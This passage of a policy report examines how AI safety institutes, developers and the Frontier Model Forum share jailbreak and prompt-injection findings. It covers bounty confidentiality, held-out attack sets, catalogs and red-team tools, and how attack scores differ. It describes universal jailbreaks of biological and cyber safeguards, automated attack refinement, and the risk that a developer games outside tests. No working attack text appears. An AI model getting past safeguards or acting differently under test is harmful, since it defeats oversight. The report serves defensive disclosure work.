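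It is harder to establish whether a finding at one company reaches its competitors, and neither of the 2025 accounts describes a case. The most likely route is through the testers, since UK AISI worked on both companies' safeguards in the same year and its staff would remember ideas from one when testing the other. They can also reuse their tools. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that refines attacks and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The testers could presumably run such a system against another company's model without revealing anything about Anthropic's.

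The Frontier Model Forum is the natural channel for companies to share findings with each other. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share its approach to a classifier for nuclear misuse with the Forum, so that other developers could build something similar with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. That approach is a method of defense, which a company can share at much less risk than a list of attacks that work on its own products and perhaps on its rivals' products.

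Other US agencies are likely to learn of a weakness that a company shows CAISI. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that regularly gives feedback on evaluations, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. This sharing may be intentional, since the agencies have expertise in weapons and intelligence that an AI company lacks.

### Whether the exchanges strengthen safeguards

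The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's biological safeguards with a universal jailbreak. The later system took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and the jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

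The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack against the earlier system, but 7 hours against the later one, which required inventing a new attack. The comparison is good evidence that published attacks were no longer enough. It is weaker evidence of how much harder developing new attacks had become, because UK AISI never had to develop one for the earlier system.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Xander Davies called the time needed to jailbreak a model a "pretty rough metric". The team took about half an hour to jailbreak some recent models and about five hours for others. On one model, biological safeguards held for about five hours, while safeguards against other kinds of harm failed in around 10 minutes.

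| Safeguards attacked | Expert time to break them |
|---|---|
| Biological, earlier system in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* | 10 minutes, using a known attack |
| Biological, later system in the same comparison | More than 7 hours |
| Biological, one model in Davies's talk | About 5 hours |
| Other kinds of harm, same model | About 10 minutes |
| Cyber, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 hours |

The last row suggests that companies have begun to defend other areas as seriously as biology. One result can't establish that, because the expert, model and requests all differed from those in the earlier tests. Expert hours may also soon become a poor measure of a model's defenses, now that UK AISI can generate universal jailbreaks automatically.

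It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the institutes. UK AISI credits additional layers of safeguards and greater efforts by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks, and its own testing was part of those efforts. Davies likewise attributes the progress to targeted investment by companies. There is only weak evidence that newer models resist attack simply because they are more capable. Using data from the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, UK AISI found that scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

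The institutes' share is still uncertain, because OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through three other testing campaigns, with more than 5,000 hours of work. Separating the effects would require comparing safeguards that an institute helped to test with similar ones that it did not, and neither company has published such a comparison. The case for the exchanges is good even without a percentage. It rests mainly on particular faults that the institutes found and the companies repaired, including two flaws that could have exposed users' accounts and a jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its defenses.

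More recently, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours, and expected further testing to uncover similar ones, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra later refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI trained Astra on attacks like those in the set, the gain against a new attack would be smaller.

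### The agreements of 2026

On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to test models before and after release. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Before the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had often given it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

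CAISI also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memorandums. NIST's announcement lists information-sharing among the purposes of the agreements. It leaves open whether CAISI may show one company an attack it found on another's model, the term that would matter most for a shared library.

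Microsoft was more specific about what it would share. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company said that it and NIST would work on adversarial testing methods and develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows". No other agreement announced that spring came so close to a common attack library. But this was a plan, and "datasets" could mean harmful requests, ordinary test questions or actual attacks.

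Microsoft made a separate agreement with UK AISI at the same time. It covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* calls for "two-way collaboration" between government and companies, but neither side mentions shared datasets in the British agreement. The two institutes could therefore test the same Microsoft model with different material, unless NIST shares its material with UK AISI. Google DeepMind (2025) had expanded its partnership with UK AISI the previous December, so by the summer of 2026 several large developers were dealing with both governments.

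### The American request to test first

This arrangement relied on a company being able to show a new model to both institutes at about the same time. The institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. As recently as July 2026, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

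In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director broke with this practice by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for US tests before giving their models to British testers. Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported the request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

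Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI by 10 September, when eWeek published *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, as Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but the gap for Mythos 5.1 was probably closer to a month.

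The administration's stated reason was to secure US systems before partners received the models. This is a serious reason when a model can find weaknesses in government networks, because each additional holder adds some risk that the model leaks before those weaknesses are repaired. It applies much less to the safeguards. eWeek points out that testers who arrive after launch can still find problems, but too late for the company to change its safeguards before anyone uses the model. OpenAI and UK AISI did their most productive work of 2025 before launch.

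During such a delay, a company might keep some of the benefit by letting UK AISI attack its new safeguards on an older model. This would test the filters and monitors, but not how well the new model itself refuses harmful requests. No company has announced such an arrangement. For now, the exchange depends on a permission that the White House withdrew and restored within weeks.

### CAISSI after the summer

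The American side of the exchange also became harder to observe. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It had still not resumed by 8 November, according to Garance Burke's Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By then the center, renamed CAISSI, had lost several staff. Its director in April lasted only days, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director. The center's annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of UK AISI's.

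The halt in publishing also makes the companies' accounts harder to check. When CAISI issued its own reports, readers could compare them with what a company said about the same model. Now the public learns about American tests mainly from system cards, in which the company chooses what to include. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of the government's voluntary testing framework.

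The informal reporting to the White House that Burke describes may become more formal. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a 12 October report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

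Critics told Burke that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence, both of which it needs. The change would more immediately affect American companies with weaknesses to report, because the officials who receive their most sensitive findings would answer to Cairncross, whose office has already asked developers to delay giving an ally's testing body, UK AISI, access to their models.

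## Deciding which attacks to disclose, and to whom

Whoever finds a working attack has to decide who else may see it. If the finder tells only the company whose model it breaks, that company can repair its safeguards, but a rival with the same weakness stays exposed. If the finder publishes the attack, every developer can respond to it, but criminals can also use it. Publication may also spoil the attack as a test item, because developers can train on it, and may reveal how a company builds its safeguards or what a government knows about weapons. If the finder keeps the attack secret, somebody else may still find it and use it.

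The holder of an attack can usually choose which details to disclose, to whom, and when. These details include the attack's existence, its class, how often it worked, its full text, and the harmful answers it produced. Engineers repairing a filter need the full text, but an official deciding whether to worry about the filter needs only the attack's class, success rate and date.

### Contamination and held-out sets

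Contamination, which only does harm in most AI tests, is partly welcome with attacks. A developer that trains its model to resist a known attack makes the model safer against it, but the attack then no longer shows how the model would cope with unfamiliar ones.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute covers this problem in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, July 2026 guidance from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry. The guidance mentions a partial remedy, the canary string, which is a unique sequence of characters that a test's owner inserts in the published files. Developers who want a clean test can search their training data for the string and drop any file that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on the files. But developers have to be willing to run the search, and the string doesn't help once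 somebody has reposted an attack without it.

ISED recommends that evaluators never release a benchmark in full. The held-out set gives them at least one uncontaminated measurement and a control for detecting contamination in the rest. Evaluators still disagree about how much to hold back. ISED expects that they will need to hold back a large share, because developers can use whatever is public to generate similar training data.

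Attack libraries are harder to split because they contain many near copies. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one participant turned a single template into 63 successful attacks. If a library's owner divided those at random, a developer who trained on the published half would probably do well on the hidden half too. The held-out score would appear valid but would be a poor measure of resistance to unfamiliar attacks. To measure that resistance, the owner has to keep each family of similar attacks entirely on one side of the split.

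An evaluator can also expose a held-out set by using it. Outside testers usually reach a proprietary model through the developer's servers, so the developer receives every test item. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that testers have only the developer's word that nobody logs the items. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, keep a "semi-private" set for this situation, and used it instead of their fully private set to test OpenAI's o3.

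Bucknall and colleagues say that a model's owner and its evaluator have a mutual privacy problem when each requires information that the other wants to keep private. In red teaming, the tester might need the design of the owner's filter to attack it efficiently, and the owner might want to see the tester's prompts to check that the tester is keeping to the agreed limits.

Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning. Software in its cars detected the official emissions test from details such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. They suggest that the company could hardly have written such precise software without knowing the test procedure so well. An AI developer wouldn't even need detection software, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place.

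There is also a good argument for sharing attacks with the developer during testing. After an early audit by the evaluation group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 supports this argument, since their close cooperation led to a series of repairs. But that work was meant to improve the safeguards. When customers or regulators will rely on a score, the tester does better to keep the attacks private until scoring is over, then hand them over for repair. Bucknall and colleagues also propose a neutral intermediary who can see both sides' secrets and, in the longer run, cryptography or secure hardware. The hardware demonstration they describe could run only benchmarks, and it still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

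### Three audiences and an invented case

Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should by default state what a test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is and whether they have a conflict of interest. The exceptions are dangerous content, insights from adversarial testing and test sets at risk of contamination, where the level of detail depends on the audience.

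The public should get enough information to understand and judge the result, such as how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, perhaps with some synthetic examples. Trusted bodies, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent overseers, may receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve their systems. ISED says evaluators could securely send a jailbreak method to the model's developer or to government institutions such as the Network's members. They should withhold from the public anything that could help a malicious user, including details from which a reader could infer the technique.

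This condition is hard to meet because even a summary can be informative. If a report named one class of attack and the one filter it defeats, a skilled reader would know where to start.

Suppose a national institute finds a universal jailbreak that gets useful answers to 18 of 20 forbidden biology requests from company A's model, 12 from company B's and 5 from company C's. A and B run their models on their own servers, while C publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The table applies the guidance to this case.

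| Recipient | What it could receive | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | The full attack and the transcripts from its own model | Whether it may learn that B and C are vulnerable too |
| Company B | The same, for its own model | Whether the institute may pass on an attack it found while testing A in confidence |
| Company C | The same, for its own model | What to do about copies that people have already downloaded |
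| Other Network members | The full attack, over a secure channel | Whether the companies can object |
| The public | The fact that such a jailbreak exists, how the institute tested it and how serious it is, without technical detail | When to publish, and whether to name the companies |

The guidance sets no timetable, but the institute should tell all three companies on the same day. If A heard first, a visible change in its safeguards might alert attackers to the weakness while B and C were still exposed. The institute should also keep some variants of the attack to itself. If it had written 40, for example, it could share 20 and use the rest to check whether each company had repaired the weakness or only taught its model to recognise the examples. Near copies are useful for this check because they show whether one repair also stops closely related attacks.

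Company C has the hardest problem because it can't recall the copies of its model on other people's computers. A and B can change a filter for all their users at once, but the text of an attack on C's model stays dangerous long after C has improved its next release. If the attack is a jailbreak that gives access to weapons advice, this is a strong reason never to publish the text. The risk is smaller for the 95 attacks that Gray Swan released from the Arena, which worked on an open-weight model but only hijacked agents in artificial scenarios.

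### How companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

Company A could also warn its competitors itself. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process by which developers would disclose to each other the significant risks they discover and the corresponding mitigations. The Frontier Model Forum now provides one. In Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, the Forum reported that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement covering three categories of information:

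- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously in harmful ways

When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, the Frontier Model Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms. By February 2026 the exchange had gone much further. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists "jailbreak repositories" among the things that members had shared, which comes close to a shared attack library. The Forum doesn't say how many attacks the repositories contain, who contributed them or whether the entries include working attack text.

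The rules on using this material are clearer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety and security. They include red teaming and safety training, which covers the use of synthetic data to close known gaps. A member may therefore train its model on a shared jailbreak. If a company ever cites a good score against the Forum's repositories, a regulator should ask whether the company trained its model on them.

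The Forum describes its legal and technical arrangements as confidential, protective of intellectual property and compliant with antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may coordinate. Antitrust law is relevant because a vulnerability report can also reveal a company's technology and plans. If company A tells company B that A's new filter fails on a certain class of attack, B may also learn how the filter works and that A is about to launch a product. Limiting the agreement to three categories and nine uses reduces that risk.

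Some legal doubt remains. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could demand to see sensitive information that a company had voluntarily given to a government agency (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A company that feared a public-records request would have good reason to describe an attack by phone rather than in writing.

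Governments are outside the agreement. The Forum's brief of May 2026 still describes sharing with government partners as something to explore, and Meserole notes that many developers deal with the US government through separate bilateral channels, including CAISI. The Forum also warns against rules that would require companies to report an attack to an authority if they share it with other companies, because companies would then share less. That is probably true, but without such a duty, six companies may know of a common weakness before any regulator does.

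Those six are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other developers received nothing under the original terms, though the Forum said in February that it intended to pilot sharing with some of them. If A and B in the invented case were members and C were not, C would have to hear about the jailbreak from the institute.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share with competitors the flaw reports they receive. This is compatible with the Forum's account, because Longpre and colleagues studied systems through which outsiders report flaws, while the Forum's exchanges are private. Companies may well share what their own red teams find without passing on reports from outsiders.

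### Confidentiality terms in bounty programs

Outsiders usually report flaws through bug bounties, which pay them for what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the confidentiality agreements in these programs may stop other affected companies from learning about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the safety research nonprofit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI, the EU AI Office and others.

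Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main examples are OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They know of no other leading developer with a comparable program. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that it would make its biology bounty an ongoing private program and double the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, that agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks.

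The Anthropic terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without express consent. Neither company's terms make clear whether a participant may warn a second company that the same attack works on its model, so a researcher without a lawyer will probably stay silent. The second company might still hear of the attack through the Frontier Model Forum, if it is a member and the first company chooses to share it, but the researcher would have no way to find out whether this had happened.

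Unlike the bounty terms, Anthropic's policy for software vulnerabilities it finds in other organisations' products normally sets an end date for secrecy. Anthropic aims to share the details after 30 days for the more serious vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch appears, if that is sooner, though it allows exceptions. A longer delay is easier to justify for a biology jailbreak, because a patch may leave close variants working. That would support withholding the text from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from another developer whose model has the same weakness.

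In 2026 Anthropic also opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model and proposed a severity scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. The channel pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biology because of outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend Fable 5 within days of launch. That is plausible, but the fields also differ in who can use a disclosure. Thousands of companies can defend themselves against a known hacking method, while few people outside the laboratories and governments have a legitimate use for a biology jailbreak.

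A similar dispute in May 2026 ended with looser terms. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model to find weaknesses in important software. Quartz (2026) reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to contracts that stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic revised its position on 18 May, saying Mythos users could share findings with others who might be exposed. An exception in the biology bounty for other affected developers would be a smaller change.

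### Why companies prefer secrecy

The companies' most straightforward reason for secrecy is that disclosing an attack too early could help someone misuse a model before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would still let agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They object to secrecy that continues after the fix and prevents even a general description of the attack.

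Companies also worry about what testers learn. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list leaks of classifier weaknesses and intellectual property among the risks of giving outsiders more access. They add that someone who evaluates models for several companies may carry unwritten knowledge from one to another. The first company would lose trade secrets, but a rival with the same flaw might get no other warning. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks with legal agreements, temporary accounts, audit trails and limits on what each evaluator sees.

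A less creditable reason for not answering a report may be fear of liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a company may be better off not replying. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Nobody outside the company knows whether it stayed silent out of legal caution or because no one was reading the inbox.

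Google's objection is more principled. When it launched a bounty for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections, though it offered up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google says it doesn't consider a reward program the right format for problems with a model's content and prefers users to report them inside the product. It has also said that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

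Google's concern about rewards is reasonable, because a company that paid for every jailbreak could spend a lot on slight variations of one weakness, as the near copies in the competitions suggest. But a company can accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product tools, they found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for unlawful content. Neither had room to explain how an attack worked, and Google didn't promise to respond to reports sent through either. These tools may be adequate for reporting one offensive answer, but not for reporting a method that works across many dangerous requests.

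### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to start by narrowing their confidentiality agreements, so that researchers can notify governments and other affected developers. They also ask for year-round reporting routes, which OpenAI's July change partly provides, and for published figures on how much companies use the Frontier Model Forum's channel.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports from vetted researchers and users, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the companies reasonable time to make repairs, after which the researcher could publish with credit and collect a bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often each model failed and how long repairs took. The Federation of American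 Scientists has proposed a different kind of clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund evaluators.

In the invented case, a single report to this body would reach A, B and C, and none of them could suppress it. This would be an improvement, but the proposal leaves difficult choices. Participating companies would fund the bounties, which could make the body reluctant to offend them. A clearinghouse that hosted working jailbreaks for every major model would also be an attractive target for thieves. And "all affected labs" could include a Chinese developer, and the US government might not want American findings shared with it.

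Software security has had a coordinating body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It receives reports of vulnerabilities, brings the affected vendors together and publishes advisories once the vendors have fixes. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for similar infrastructure for AI and protections for outside researchers.

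FLARE-AI, an open-source form released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is a partial answer. It turns one report into a standard file and offers to send it to several recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing forms asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients wanted to know whether the reporter had already made a flaw public, because that changes how urgent it is, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

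A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such material and redirects it to the proper authorities. The form then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The reporter can then download the file and send it personally, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, so it doesn't create a central target as a clearinghouse would.

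One of its routes leads to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts and the Software Engineering Institute's AI security team review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also issue a public vulnerability note and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software flaw. This process could work well for conventional flaws like the two in ChatGPT Agent. It suits jailbreaks less well, because a jailbreak may work on a dozen models to different degrees and no single patch will fix it.

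FLARE-AI can't oblige anyone to act on a report. At launch, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). It preselects recipients based on the report's content, and these may include incident databases as well as developers. This is convenient for reporting a biased answer or a privacy leak. Someone with a working biology jailbreak should check the recipients before submitting a report, because a database meant to inform the public is the wrong place for the jailbreak text.

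### What governments should share with one another

The Canadian guidance treats the Network's members as suitable recipients of jailbreak methods. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, is more cautious. Thurnherr argues that the British and American institutes should by default not give the whole Network information that contains sensitive company property, or that could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if leaked. They might still share it with a particular ally.

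Evaluation standards, incident definitions and software such as Inspect are easy cases for sharing, which Thurnherr calls "No Brainers". Detailed evaluation methods fall into a "Gray Area", because a criminal could use the same techniques to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Until a model is released, the institutes should treat access to it and the results of testing it as "High Trust".

Thurnherr doesn't classify attack libraries separately, but the tests are easy to apply. An old attack that every major developer has blocked could go to the whole Network. A jailbreak that still works on a released model belongs in the gray area at best, and one from a confidential test of an unreleased model would reveal company secrets as well as an unfixed weakness. So the most useful entries are also the hardest to share. This fits the Network's public output, which is mainly common rules and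 joint exercises.

Thurnherr gives heavy weight to company trust. The British and American institutes depend on voluntary access, so a company that saw its vulnerabilities circulating among ten governments could stop cooperating. A body with legal powers, such as the EU AI Office, would face less of this risk and could share more of what it learns, if the law's confidentiality rules allow it.

Thurnherr also mentions a drawback of sharing that is unrelated to leaks. If the institutes avoid all duplication, they may end up with a research monoculture in which nobody checks anyone else's methods. Two institutes will probably find more vulnerabilities if they attack a model separately and then compare results than if they start from the same set of attacks.

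## Making the same test run and score alike in different organisations

Two institutes that attack a model separately can compare their findings only if they mean the same thing by an attack's name, can run each other's tests, and count successes the same way. Names are the easiest of these to agree on, and scoring is the hardest.

### Common names

MITRE, OWASP and NIST each publish a catalog of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or stealing data. OWASP's 2025 list ranks the ten main risks for people who build applications on language models. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and can control. All three cover indirect prompt injection, but they classify it differently.

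| Catalog | Indirect prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A variety of prompt injection | A separate technique |
| OWASP (2025) | Part of "Prompt Injection", the top-ranked risk | Part of the same entry |
| NIST (March 2025) | A separate class, divided by the attacker's goal | Part of "direct prompting attacks" |

Suppose a laboratory finds 30 indirect prompt injections, 10 injections typed directly into the chat and 20 jailbreaks. Under OWASP's headings it would report 60 prompt injections. Under ATLAS it would report 40 prompt injections and 20 jailbreaks, and under NIST's taxonomy 30 indirect injections and 30 direct prompting attacks. A colleague who receives only the OWASP total can't work out the other figures without rereading the attacks. OWASP also counts accidents, such as a document that unintentionally diverts a model, whereas ATLAS and NIST deal with deliberate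 attacks.

The Network ran into this problem in its own work. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), its report on testing in ten languages, has a category called "Jailbreaking (prompt injection)". The items come from a prompt-injection dataset by Meta, and many check whether a model will reveal a password it has been told to protect. A model could fail all of these and still refuse to help with a weapon, so the category's results are not evidence about jailbreaks in the usual sense.

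A library can avoid most of this confusion by recording each attack's class under all three catalogs, which adds two fields to each entry.

### Common software

According to UK AISI's *Tutorial*, its testing framework, Inspect, divides a test into a dataset of test items, a solver that produces an answer to each one, and a scorer that grades the answers. A solver can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many steps. For the invented attack that makes an email assistant end its summary with "pineapple", the dataset would hold the emails, the solver would be the assistant with access to the inbox, and the scorer would check for the word.

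Testers can change one part and keep the others. UK AISI suggests writing tasks that work with any solver, so that a second laboratory could run the same emails against its own assistant. But this flexibility makes it easy to change a test without noticing. Inspect's standard scorer for grading answers with a language model uses the model under test as the grader unless the tester names another. A laboratory that tests two models with this default has therefore used two different graders, and the more lenient one may look like the better model.

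Singapore's Moonshot, made by the AI Verify Foundation, divides the work differently. (It is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese model developer.) Its basic unit is a recipe, which combines a dataset, an optional prompt template, a metric and a grading scale, according to a copy of the project's readme on ecosyste.ms. A cookbook is a collection of recipes, and a connector links Moonshot to a model. Moonshot also has attack modules that generate adversarial prompts automatically.

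Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are more specialised. The developer blog youngju.dev (2026) describes garak as centred on known attacks. Contributors can add newly published jailbreaks to garak as "probes", so the tool is also a public attack library. PyRIT generates attacks during the test. Future AGI's *Open Source LLM Red Team Frameworks Compared 2026*, a software vendor's guide, explains that such tools track the conversation, transform the attacker's text, score each response and decide what to try next.

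| Tool | Where its attacks come from | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Whatever the tester loads or writes | UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, other government institutions |
| Moonshot | Datasets and automatic attack modules | Singapore AISI, and developers who follow Singapore's testing guidelines |
| PyRIT | An automated attacker that adapts to the target | Microsoft's AI red team, which released it in 2024 |
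| garak | Stored probes based on known attacks | Model and application developers, for baseline checks before release |

Inspect has the best-documented user base. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its cloud platform on it. More than 240 people have contributed code, whereas Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* counted about 50 in 2024. The collection of ready-made evaluations has passed 200. Moonshot relies more on official backing. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, says that its recommended tests will gradually become available in Moonshot. There is less evidence of who uses garak, because youngju.dev describes kinds of user without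 naming any.

Moving a complete test between these four tools generally requires rewriting it. A list of prompts moves easily, although Inspect's tutorial notes that outside datasets rarely use its field names and shows how to convert them. The solver and scorer are programs written for one framework, so somebody has to rebuild them for another. PyRIT's attacks are harder still to move, because the next message depends on the target's last reply. Someone could save the finished conversations and replay them elsewhere, but the attack would no longer adapt to the target's replies.

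Rebuilding can also change what a test measures. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Network's exercise on agents, which ran half its work on Moonshot and half on Inspect. For the Moonshot half, the participants drew on seven public benchmarks and a new set of tasks from Kenya. One of the benchmarks had agents visiting websites, so the participants redesigned its tasks around simulated tools. Another used a language model to generate each tool's output as the test ran, and they replaced it with fixed, handwritten tools so that agents in every language would face the same conditions. They also turned questions about how to do something into instructions to do it. These changes were sensible, but scores from the exercise can no longer be compared with published scores on the original benchmarks.

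The half of the exercise that used Inspect shows that sharing can be easier. It used a version of the Cybench hacking benchmark, and agents to run it, that CAISI had written and published. The other governments could use this code even though the United States took no part in the exercise.

### Common scoring

Two laboratories can run the same software and still report different attack success rates. Suppose two models, X and Y, each give 100 responses to the same attacks.

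| Response | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and gives no help | 55 | 70 |
| Warns the user, then gives usable help | 15 | 5 |
| Gives usable help without a warning | 10 | 20 |
| Seems to comply, but the answer is useless | 20 | 5 |

Three laboratories now score these responses. The first counts everything except a refusal as a success. The second counts only usable help, and experts decide which responses qualify. The third also counts only usable help, but it uses a language model as the judge, and the model misclassifies responses that open with a warning as refusals.

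| Scoring | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except a refusal | 45% | 30% |
| Usable help, judged by experts | 25% | 25% |
| Usable help, judged by the language model | 10% | 20% |

Model X does worse under the broad rule, the same under the narrow one, and better when the faulty judge scores it. More attempts wouldn't resolve this, because the laboratories disagree about what to count, not about how the models behaved.

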